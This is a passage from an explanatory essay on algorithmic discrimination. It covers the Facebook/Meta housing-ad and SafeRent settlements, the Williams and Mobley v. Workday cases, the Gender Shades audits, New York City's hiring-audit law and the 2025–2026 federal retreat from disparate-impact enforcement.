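Second, the employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It might do this with evidence that applicants who score well on the software later do better work. Barocas and Selbst expected this step to protect data mining.

Third, if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would serve the employer's purpose but that the employer refuses to adopt. Obermeyer and colleagues produced this kind of evidence about health-care software by changing what the model predicted.

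Age discrimination claims are easier for employers to defend against. An employer can win by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the plaintiff cannot then win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

### Facebook's housing advertisements and SafeRent

In October 2016, Julia Angwin and Terry Parris Jr. of ProPublica bought an advertisement in Facebook's housing category and used the site's menus to exclude people whom Facebook associated with African American, Asian American or Hispanic interests. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. The company promised to prevent such advertisements, but a year later ProPublica bought more, again excluding groups such as African Americans and Spanish speakers. Fair housing groups then ran their own tests and sued Facebook in March 2018.

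Facebook argued that federal law protected it from liability for what advertisers did. The court never ruled on this, because in March 2019 Facebook settled with the housing groups, the ACLU and others. Without admitting wrongdoing, it paid just under $5 million and agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, sex or postcode.

The 2019 settlement dealt mainly with advertisers' choices and left open whether Facebook's own software favoured some groups when choosing who saw an advertisement, as outside tests had suggested. The US Justice Department sued over this in June 2022 and settled the same day. The company, by then called Meta, agreed to drop a tool for finding people who resembled an advertiser's customers. It also agreed to build a system to reduce differences by race and sex between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those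 who saw it. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and again admitted no liability.

The parties later agreed on numerical targets. By the end of 2023, the difference was to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of covered advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% by estimated race. An independent reviewer was to check the results. The penalty was trivial for Meta, but the targets let outsiders measure whether the company had kept its promise, which they largely could not do under the 2019 settlement.

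SafeRent's software scored rental applicants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a voucher that would pay much of her rent and a reference from a longtime landlord. Her score was 324, and the building required 443. Her lawyers argued that the software gave weight to old debts but ignored the voucher, and so disadvantaged Black and Hispanic tenants.

SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions. In July 2023 a federal judge in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions* refused to dismiss the main claims against the company, and it settled in 2024 for $2.275 million. The settlement bars SafeRent for five years from scoring applicants with vouchers unless an independent fair housing organisation has validated the score. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing and said it still believed its scores were lawful.

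Both cases changed products used across the country, but neither reached the second step of a disparate impact claim, so they leave open whether a company can defend a discriminatory score by showing that it predicts well.

### Williams v. Detroit

Harm is easier to attribute to software when the software leads police to an individual. In 2018 someone stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Police ran a blurry image from the security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him out of a set of photographs. Police arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

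Williams had an obvious concrete injury, and records of the arrest linked it to the search. His suit claimed that police had violated his right not to be arrested without good reason, so he did not have to prove that the software made more mistakes with Black faces. For the same reason, the case adds little to what NIST's tests showed about error rates.

Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 without a court finding it liable. Its police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or on the basis of a photo line-up that directly follows one. The city also agreed to review every case since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. Williams's arrest was a single case, but a review like this can begin to show how many people were affected.

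### Mobley v. Workday

Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) attributes the small number of lawsuits over hiring software to the complexity of the technology and to the fact that job applicants seldom see how an employer sorted them. It describes the case that Derek Mobley filed in February 2023 as the first to challenge AI screening so broadly.

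Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting platform, and all of them rejected him. One rejection came from Hewlett Packard, for a job with the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there. Another arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, it did not adequately explain how discrimination law applied to a software company or which practice had caused a disparity. She allowed him to amend it.

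#### A software company as an employer's agent

Federal discrimination statutes cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a software company can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates. A spreadsheet's maker would not be liable if an employer used the program to sort applicants by date of birth and then rejected everyone over 40, because the program played no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools did play a part in such decisions.

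At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be.

She rejected two other theories. Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. He also had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate, and knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect does not amount to intent. His disparate impact claims went ahead.

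Lin based this on the number and timing of the rejections and on allegations about biased training data. She also accepted research on bias in algorithms and Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool as support for the claim that the software was the cause. Reuters's account of Amazon's tool therefore helped Mobley reach discovery against a different company.

A run of 100 rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it sounds. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, draws on Reuters reporting and gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024 as more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. Real applicants differ in their qualifications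 and in how much competition they face, so such runs are probably more common. Workday's platform handles so many applications that many people would have a run of rejections like Mobley's even if its software were fair.

#### The 2025 certification

Mobley then asked to bring his age claim as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. Lin agreed in the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued that May. The collective covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and did not receive a recommendation from its AI. The AI must have "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" each applicant, and the result must have gone to the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

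One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin said someone with a "low" label might qualify, but left the parties to work out the cutoff.

Workday objected that employers can switch its AI features off and that applicants' qualifications vary. It also said employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period, so a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to join. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep the people affected from hearing about the case.

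The certification was preliminary, and its only direct effect was to allow the plaintiffs to notify other applicants. The test was little stricter than the one for pleading, and Lin did not find that the software discriminated. She also considered standing. Applicants who intended to apply through Workday again could ask for an injunction without showing that they would have got the job, because having to compete on unequal terms was itself an injury. Their qualifications could still affect whether they could claim damages. As in *TransUnion*, what plaintiffs had to show depended on whether they wanted damages or an injunction.

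The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the agency cited guidance on AI and adverse impact that it later deleted as part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact.

#### Who has the data

In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to people scored by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. The plaintiffs then needed data to compare how the software had treated different groups.

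*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 order in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler let Workday withhold its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs. She ruled that attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday had said that its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that this did not waive the privilege. A company can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias and keep the results from the people suing it. In June 2026, Workday told reporters that it "rigorously" tested its products to make sure they did not harm protected groups.

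Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' records of applicants. Workday's contracts let it release those records under a court order, but she found that the contracts did not give Workday legal control of them. Some of the employers the plaintiffs approached had told them to ask Workday instead. Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools for its own hiring.

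This dispute shows a limit of compelled disclosure. Obermeyer and colleagues found what they needed in one hospital's records. In the Workday case, the information is spread across Workday and hundreds of employers, so a court order to one of them may not be enough.

#### The June 2026 ruling

By then other named plaintiffs had joined Mobley, with further claims about sex and disability. On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss the claims under California's discrimination law, even for applicants who lived and sought jobs outside the state, because Workday had allegedly designed and run the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* adds that under California law Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove a case against each employer first.

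Lin also allowed a claim that the software can use signs of illness, such as medical leave, as proxies for disability. According to HR Dive, the plaintiff who brought it has asthma and has survived cancer. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

#### Whether the AI scored the applicants

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes for their claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and separately asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings.

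Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them at all. It says the three tools at issue came from two different companies and learned from different data, and that employers decide whether to use them and whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

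If this account of the expert's work is right, the age claim has a serious problem. The first step of a disparate impact case is to compare older and younger applicants, which cannot be done with only a count of rejected older people. But missing data do not show that the software is fair, and Workday had successfully resisted demands for its own bias tests and its customers' applicant records.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the tools and from nearly 500 that had not. This undercuts the inference that Lin drew in 2024, when Workday's platform was the common factor in Mobley's rejections. If most of the employers were not using the AI, something else must explain many of the rejections. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether the AI treated older applicants worse where employers did use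 it. To show that, the plaintiffs would need to know how younger applicants fared at the same 112 companies.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's software puts any group at a disadvantage.

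## What made companies and lawmakers act

Companies have sometimes responded much faster without a lawsuit. In their *Gender Shades* test, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found errors in IBM's face-analysis software. IBM released a new version 66 days after they reported the errors, although they had no legal power over the company and had not shown that the errors had injured anyone.

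### The second Gender Shades test

People who find a security flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Buolamwini and Gebru released their results in a similar way. On 19 December 2017 they sent their paper, without the companies' names in it, to Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The names became public the following February, first in the New York Times and then at a conference, where Buolamwini also presented the results of IBM's update.

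In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' products in August 2018 on the same portraits of parliamentarians. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered. Amazon was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos was a small firm that had responded publicly to the first study. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for its worst-served and best-served groups.

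| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All five products still made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. But Microsoft's now mislabelled fewer than 2% of them, down from 21%, and IBM's 17%, down from 35%. Overall error rates also fell at all three companies, so they had not narrowed the gap by making the software worse for everyone else.

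IBM had reported a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women, 3.5% on its own copy of the test. It had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted whichever label the software scored as more likely. Without an independent second test, customers would have had only IBM's figure.

The companies' updated software may do less well on faces outside the *Gender Shades* test set, because the paper described its portraits in enough detail for a company to rebuild the set and tune its software to it. To address the bias, IBM also assembled a large new collection of faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr without knowing they would be used in face recognition research.

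### Whether naming companies made the difference

Raji and Buolamwini suggested that naming several competitors at once had put pressure on each, because none wanted to be the one that had not fixed its product. Amazon's and Kairos's poor results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Nobody had run the test on their products in 2017, so those products may have started out worse and improved just as quickly as the named companies' products. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that they couldn't tell how quickly the two companies' products had improved.

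The companies' own announcements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both cited *Gender Shades* when they released their updates, so the study very probably influenced them. The companies received advance notice, bad publicity and a comparison with their rivals within a few weeks, so it is harder to tell which of these mattered.

Buolamwini's private warning to Amazon may have worked, but too late to affect the August 2018 test. According to SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*, she sent the company preliminary results about seven months before the second study came out in January 2019. She got no reply, and the product had not improved when she and Raji retested it a couple of months later. In November 2018, about five months after her letter and before the public naming, Amazon released what it called a significant set of improvements. Microsoft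 had taken about six months to respond to its own advance notice.

In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon Web Services, called Raji and Buolamwini's study of Rekognition misleading. He pointed out that they had tested facial analysis, not facial recognition, which uses different technology and training data. He also objected that they had used an outdated version and had not stated a confidence level. Amazon had tested the latest version on more than 12,000 photographs of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups.

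The think tank ITIF agreed with Amazon that the two technologies were different. In its *Note to Press* (2019), ITIF described the coverage as part of a "privacy panic cycle", but it also wanted the government laboratory NIST to build a representative set of faces and test cloud products such as Amazon's.

Wood was right that error rates for one task are weak evidence about the other. But Amazon sold both features, and the one that Raji and Buolamwini tested mislabelled 31% of darker-skinned women, 7% of lighter-skinned women, 1% of darker-skinned men and no lighter-skinned men, according to WHYY's *Researchers say Amazon face-detection technology shows bias*. The November update could have fixed this for later customers, but it could not change what customers had been using in August. Amazon did not publish the error rates from its own test, so readers could not compare the results of the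 two tests.

Wood repeated Amazon's earlier advice that police should use only matches with a confidence score of at least 99%. That advice had left unclear what threshold police actually used. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reports that the Washington County Sheriff's Office told the news site Gizmodo it did not set or use a threshold.

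### From error rates to bans

In April 2019 at least 25 prominent AI researchers, including some from Google, Facebook and Microsoft, called on Amazon to stop selling face recognition to the police. They said the technology was biased against women and people of colour, as Metz and Singer reported in *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*. Their letter described Amazon's response to the research as "disappointing", according to Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*.

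The AI experts were joining an existing campaign, and some of its members had a different objection. In its *ACLU Comment on Letter from Top A.I. Experts*, the ACLU of Northern California welcomed them as a "uniquely authoritative voice" alongside consumers, shareholders and civil rights groups, but argued that face recognition gave governments unprecedented power to track and control people. Companies can answer complaints about errors by making their products more accurate, but greater accuracy strengthens the objection to surveillance. One witness told the House Oversight Committee that weak technical standards could lead to "checkbox certification", in which a vendor claims its product is fair without considering how it will be used. The witness wanted governments and companies to stop using face recognition in sensitive settings.

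San Francisco banned its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition in May 2019. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer. Supporters of such restrictions could cite the error rates as evidence. Kamala Harris, then a senator, referred to *Gender Shades* in letters to federal agencies, and Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to the police. But the ACLU had begun its campaign for local control of police surveillance in 2016, before *Gender Shades*, and its case did not depend on how often the software made mistakes, so it is hard to say whether any of the three cities would have voted differently without the tests.

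Police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, a Black man, at the end of May 2020, and protests spread across the country. In June, within a few days of each other, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not let the police use its software until Congress regulated the technology.

The protests are the best explanation of the timing. Amazon had known about the error rates for about two years and had publicly rejected them for more than one. NIST's much larger test had come out in December 2019, and none of the three companies had responded with a moratorium. They also weren't responding to a known victim, because Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit became public only later that June.

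But the protesters were marching against police violence, which did not make face recognition an obvious thing for a company to give up. Researchers and campaigners had spent two years connecting the software to racial injustice and asking the companies to withdraw it from police use, so companies that wanted to show they were responding had a specific demand they could meet. The measurements probably affected what the companies conceded more than when they conceded it. The concessions were voluntary and did not bind the specialist firms that supply face recognition to many police forces.

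### Which investigations led to change

The researchers who signed the letter to Amazon could draw on a field that had barely existed five years earlier. In December 2014 Solon Barocas and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning at a larger AI conference. In 2018 the subject got its own conference, where Buolamwini presented *Gender Shades*. That conference, now called FAccT, has become one of the main places where researchers publish audits.

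In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues searched computing conferences from 2018 to 2022 and found 341 academic audit studies, including 55 from FAccT. They then looked at examples of audits by journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms, consultants and companies, and noted what each had changed.

They found that most of the academic studies identified problems without calling for a particular change. Among studies that tested a product, model or algorithm, 33% of abstracts mentioned some form of the word "bias", but only 14% mentioned "accountability". Many prominent papers had co-authors at large technology companies, who usually examined their own employers' systems. The academic audits with the most visible effects named a company in public and then attracted reporters, campaigners or regulators, as *Gender Shades* did.

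Birhane and colleagues judged that journalism had the most impact. They credited reporters with helping to end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients, and with prompting the US government to act over Facebook's housing advertisements. Civil society groups and lawyers representing people harmed by a system also had clear successes. Foxglove, a British legal nonprofit, helped overturn an algorithm that graded school-leaving exams and another that sorted visa applications.

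Consultants hired by the company they were examining achieved much less. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from a firm called ORCAA and set the audit's scope. HireVue later stopped analysing candidates' faces, but only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

The ranking compares a broad collection of conference papers with the work of only two newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, which Birhane and colleagues chose for their prominence. Such newsrooms are prominent partly because some of their investigations led to change, which tilts the comparison in their favor. A fairer comparison would include investigations that nobody acted on, since the academic sample includes papers that nobody acted on.

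Credit is also hard to divide. Facebook changed its housing advertisements after reports by ProPublica, lawsuits by fair housing groups, academic tests and action by the Justice Department. The reporting may have been essential at the start but not enough to bring about the change by itself.

Comparing some of the best-known cases by what followed gives a more detailed picture than a ranking.

| Method | Case | What followed | Who could compel a change |
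|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test | *Gender Shades* | Three companies improved their products | Nobody |
| Journalism | COMPAS risk scores | Wisconsin's Supreme Court required warnings but let judges keep using the scores | The court |
| Research on internal data | Health-care algorithm | The manufacturer worked on a fix, but many similar tools stayed in use | Nobody |
| Official test | NIST's face recognition report | Buyers could compare products by their errors | Nobody |
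| Public inquiry | Dutch childcare benefits | The government resigned a month later | Parliament |
| Lawsuit | SafeRent's tenant scores | SafeRent paid $2.275 million and accepted limits for five years | A court |

In these cases, companies volunteered changes that made their products more accurate. SafeRent paid compensation and restricted its scores only after a judge refused to dismiss the case against it. The moratoria on police use of face recognition went further than most voluntary changes and required a national protest movement.

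The quality of the evidence does not predict the size of the response. Obermeyer and colleagues showed more about the cause of a disparity than Buolamwini and Gebru did, but the two studies led to similar kinds of change. Birhane and colleagues found that audits were more effective when they named a specific target and made a specific demand.

### Audits as a legal requirement in New York City

The audits described so far depended on someone choosing to investigate. New York City tried to make testing routine with *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent "bias audit" that includes a test for disparate impact. Employers must repeat the audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The law took effect in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first in the world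 to require such audits of commercial systems.

Local Law 144 sets no limit on how biased a tool's results can be. If a tool selects women at half the rate of men, the employer complies by publishing that figure, though it may still be breaking federal law. The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with bad results, so employers would buy fairer tools.

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice about the tool. Among the 267 with vacancies in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

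An employer without a published audit might be ignoring the law, might not use an automated hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool wasn't covered, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the tool replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, a tool does this when an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and have different obligations, depending on how each describes its own hiring process.

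Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

In the published results, only nine of 386 ratios between groups fell below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, break that rule. Several added that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

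Those clients may have had good legal advice. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. A published ratio below 80% could help a plaintiff through the first step of a disparate impact case, a step Mobley's lawyers have struggled to complete for lack of data. Under the law, an employer that published a bad result therefore took on a risk that a silent employer avoided.

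For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every published audit and had found 116 by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software. The city kept no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the record needed to see whether a tool had improved.

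Many audits also lacked information about applicants' race or sex. Suppose an employer knows the sex of 100 men and 100 women, and its tool advances 50 of the men and 42 of the women. The women's rate is 84% of the men's, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. If 20 rejected applicants who didn't state their sex were also women, the tool advanced 42 of 120 women, or 35%. That is 70% of the men's rate, so the tool fails. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a violation this way.

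The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law mainly by waiting for complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, who called the enforcement ineffective. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same set.

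The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and has a new commissioner, Sam Levine. That November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. Five years after the city passed a law to produce evidence about automated employment tools, New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) ordered a study of how those tools affect employees.

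Local Law 144 produced 116 audits, most of which would probably not otherwise be public. The Justice Department's 2022 settlement with Meta also required independent checks. Unlike the law, the settlement did not let the company decide whether it was covered, and it set numerical targets that Meta had to meet.

### Advantages the field did not create

Congress had banned discrimination in employment in 1964 and in housing in 1968, so critics who found a disparity in hiring software did not have to persuade lawmakers that discrimination was wrong. Regulators had even set a threshold for such disparities, the four-fifths rule. Evidence was less useful where the law did not apply. Staples' customers in poorer areas, for example, had no obvious discrimination claim over its higher prices. Legal pressure was not always necessary, since Microsoft and IBM fixed their face-analysis products without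 a court order. It mattered more when a company had something to lose by changing.

The critics also had allies with lawyers, members and decades of experience, who could sustain a case for years. Few academics could have done that on their own. Fair housing groups had tested landlords for discrimination long before they tested Facebook, and they could file a lawsuit based on a news report. The ACLU challenged Idaho's formula for setting care budgets in court and campaigned against face recognition city by city.

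The systems were also easier to investigate because they made the same kind of decision repeatedly. ProPublica could calculate error rates for COMPAS, and Buolamwini could run a repaired product on the same faces to see how much it had improved. If a system makes a single momentous decision, investigators can't calculate an error rate or repeat the test afterwards.

Finally, some of the people harmed could be identified and could describe what had happened to them. Robert Williams and the tenant Mary Louis, for example, gave reporters a story and courts a plaintiff with a concrete injury. This advantage was rarer than the others, because most rejected applicants never learn how a program scored them. New York's law was supposed to help by requiring employers to tell applicants about such tools, but it let employers decide whether they had anything to disclose.

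## How far the demand was met

By the mid-2020s, people who warned about algorithmic bias could point to court records, government tests and hundreds of audits. Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre on geopolitics and technology, still dismissed the concern much as sceptics had in 2014. Discussing priorities for President Trump's second administration, he called it "a solution in search of a problem that really doesn't exist" and said there "really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quoted him as one of several people who wanted more evidence before governments regulated AI. By September 2025 he was a White House adviser, according to Axios' *White House adviser says AI job fears "underestimate" workers* (2025).

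Helberg was wrong that the problem doesn't exist. The maker of the health-care algorithm found the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Helberg's remark about "massive" evidence is harder to dismiss if he meant the size of the harm. Nobody has counted the patients who became sicker because that algorithm ranked them too low, or the people who lost a job because of biased hiring software. But companies hold most of the records needed for such a count, and some have fought to keep them private.

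### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Unlike Helberg's objection, which was about evidence, the Trump administration's main argument against disparate impact was about what the law should forbid, so better measurements could not have refuted it.

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress added it to Title VII in 1991, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. On 23 April 2025 Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In the order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reproduces, he told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review pending lawsuits and past settlements. He also told the attorney general to begin repealing the rules that applied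 disparate impact to organisations receiving federal money, and to consider whether federal law overrode similar state laws.

Trump's stated reason was that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. He argued that employers respond by balancing their workforce by race, which violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal treatment, and that fear of lawsuits keeps them from using job-related tests. Civil rights groups replied in The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order* that he had fundamentally misunderstood the law. The presumption is weaker than he claimed, because showing a disparity is only the first step of a plaintiff's case.

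An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under Title VII. But agencies can change their own rules, and several did in 2026. The Transportation Department rescinded its disparate-impact provisions in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July the Education Department decided to treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination was intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The health department also dropped the disparate-impact standard (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

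These changes matter more than they would in employment law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under such rules, so only the agencies could enforce them. If a federally funded hospital now uses software that underestimates Black patients' needs, and nobody intended this, the health department has much less basis to act.

Federal agencies also weakened protections in lending and hiring. The Federal Trade Commission, whose 2016 report had warned about big data and poor consumers, stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed or narrowed three protections in its main fair-lending rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October, arguing that the changes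 undermined equal access to credit, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Also in October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) withdrew its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

The legal argument behind these changes became more specific on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's hiring guidelines unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office relied on a week-old Supreme Court decision about Alabama's electoral maps. The office argued that the guidelines impose liability for unequal results "without regard to an employer's likely intent". It said an employer should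 only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and that the plaintiff should then have to find an alternative that works equally well.

Suppose hiring software rejects everyone who lives more than ten miles from the workplace, because they tend to quit sooner. It passes 70% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, so the Black pass rate is 57% of the white rate. Under the older test, the employer has to show that the rule is a business necessity. Under the office's test, a plausible link between distance and quitting would probably be enough, which is the kind of outcome Barocas and Selbst feared.

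In a reply summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the office misdescribed how the standard of proof works and misread the statute's text and purpose. They have the better case on the first point, since employers can already defend a practice that produces unequal results. But the office's worry about racial balancing has some basis, because a company can avoid having to defend its software by adjusting it until the groups' results match. Meta, for instance, agreed to measure and reduce racial differences in who saw housing advertisements, using estimates of users' race. Supporters and opponents disagree about whether such adjustments correct discrimination or are a new form of it, and no audit can settle that.

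Most algorithmic discrimination is probably unintended, so a government that pursues only intentional discrimination will miss much of it. Sethi (2025) made this point in *The Trump Administration's War on 'DEI' Will Enable AI-Powered Job Discrimination*, two months after Trump's order. Rules that require companies to test their software also depend on the doctrine of disparate impact. *Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, found that the most common way to regulate AI bias was to require companies to test, report or adjust their systems' results. It describes disparate impact as the counterpart to such rules in existing law.

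The EEOC has also moved to collect less evidence. In July 2026 it voted to scrap the EEO-1 report, in which larger employers give the race and sex of their workers by type of job. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged readers to object before public comments closed in August. The reports leave out applicants whom software rejected, so they can't reveal a biased tool by themselves, but they can suggest which employers to investigate. Similar reports were among the few records that a judge ordered Workday to hand over. The EEOC was also close to withdrawing its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If these are the 1978 guidelines, as the description suggests, withdrawing them would also remove the four-fifths rule.

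### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado passed the first broad state law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those that used them would also have had to assess the systems' effects and let people appeal to a human where possible. Unlike New York City's law, it would have required companies to act on bias as well as measure it.

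Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations. He worried about the burden on technology companies and objected that the law regulated results regardless of intent. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and relies more on notices, explanations and human review.

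The Trump administration had been pressing states to retreat. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, arguing that Colorado's law could force models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes. This can happen when two groups have different base rates, because equalising their error rates may require less accurate predictions. But the developers of the health-care algorithm could have reduced its bias by predicting illness instead of costs, which would also have made it better at finding sick patients.

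Critics of the state bills also thought the bills came too early. *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, from the free-market think tank R Street, traces the bills to a belief in the Biden administration that algorithms were inherently unsafe or biased, and objects to preemptive rules. Castro and Korte had similarly asked legislators in 2014 to wait for specific problems. By 2024 there were specific problems in hiring, housing and health care, which weakened the objection, although a single law covering all these fields could still be badly designed.

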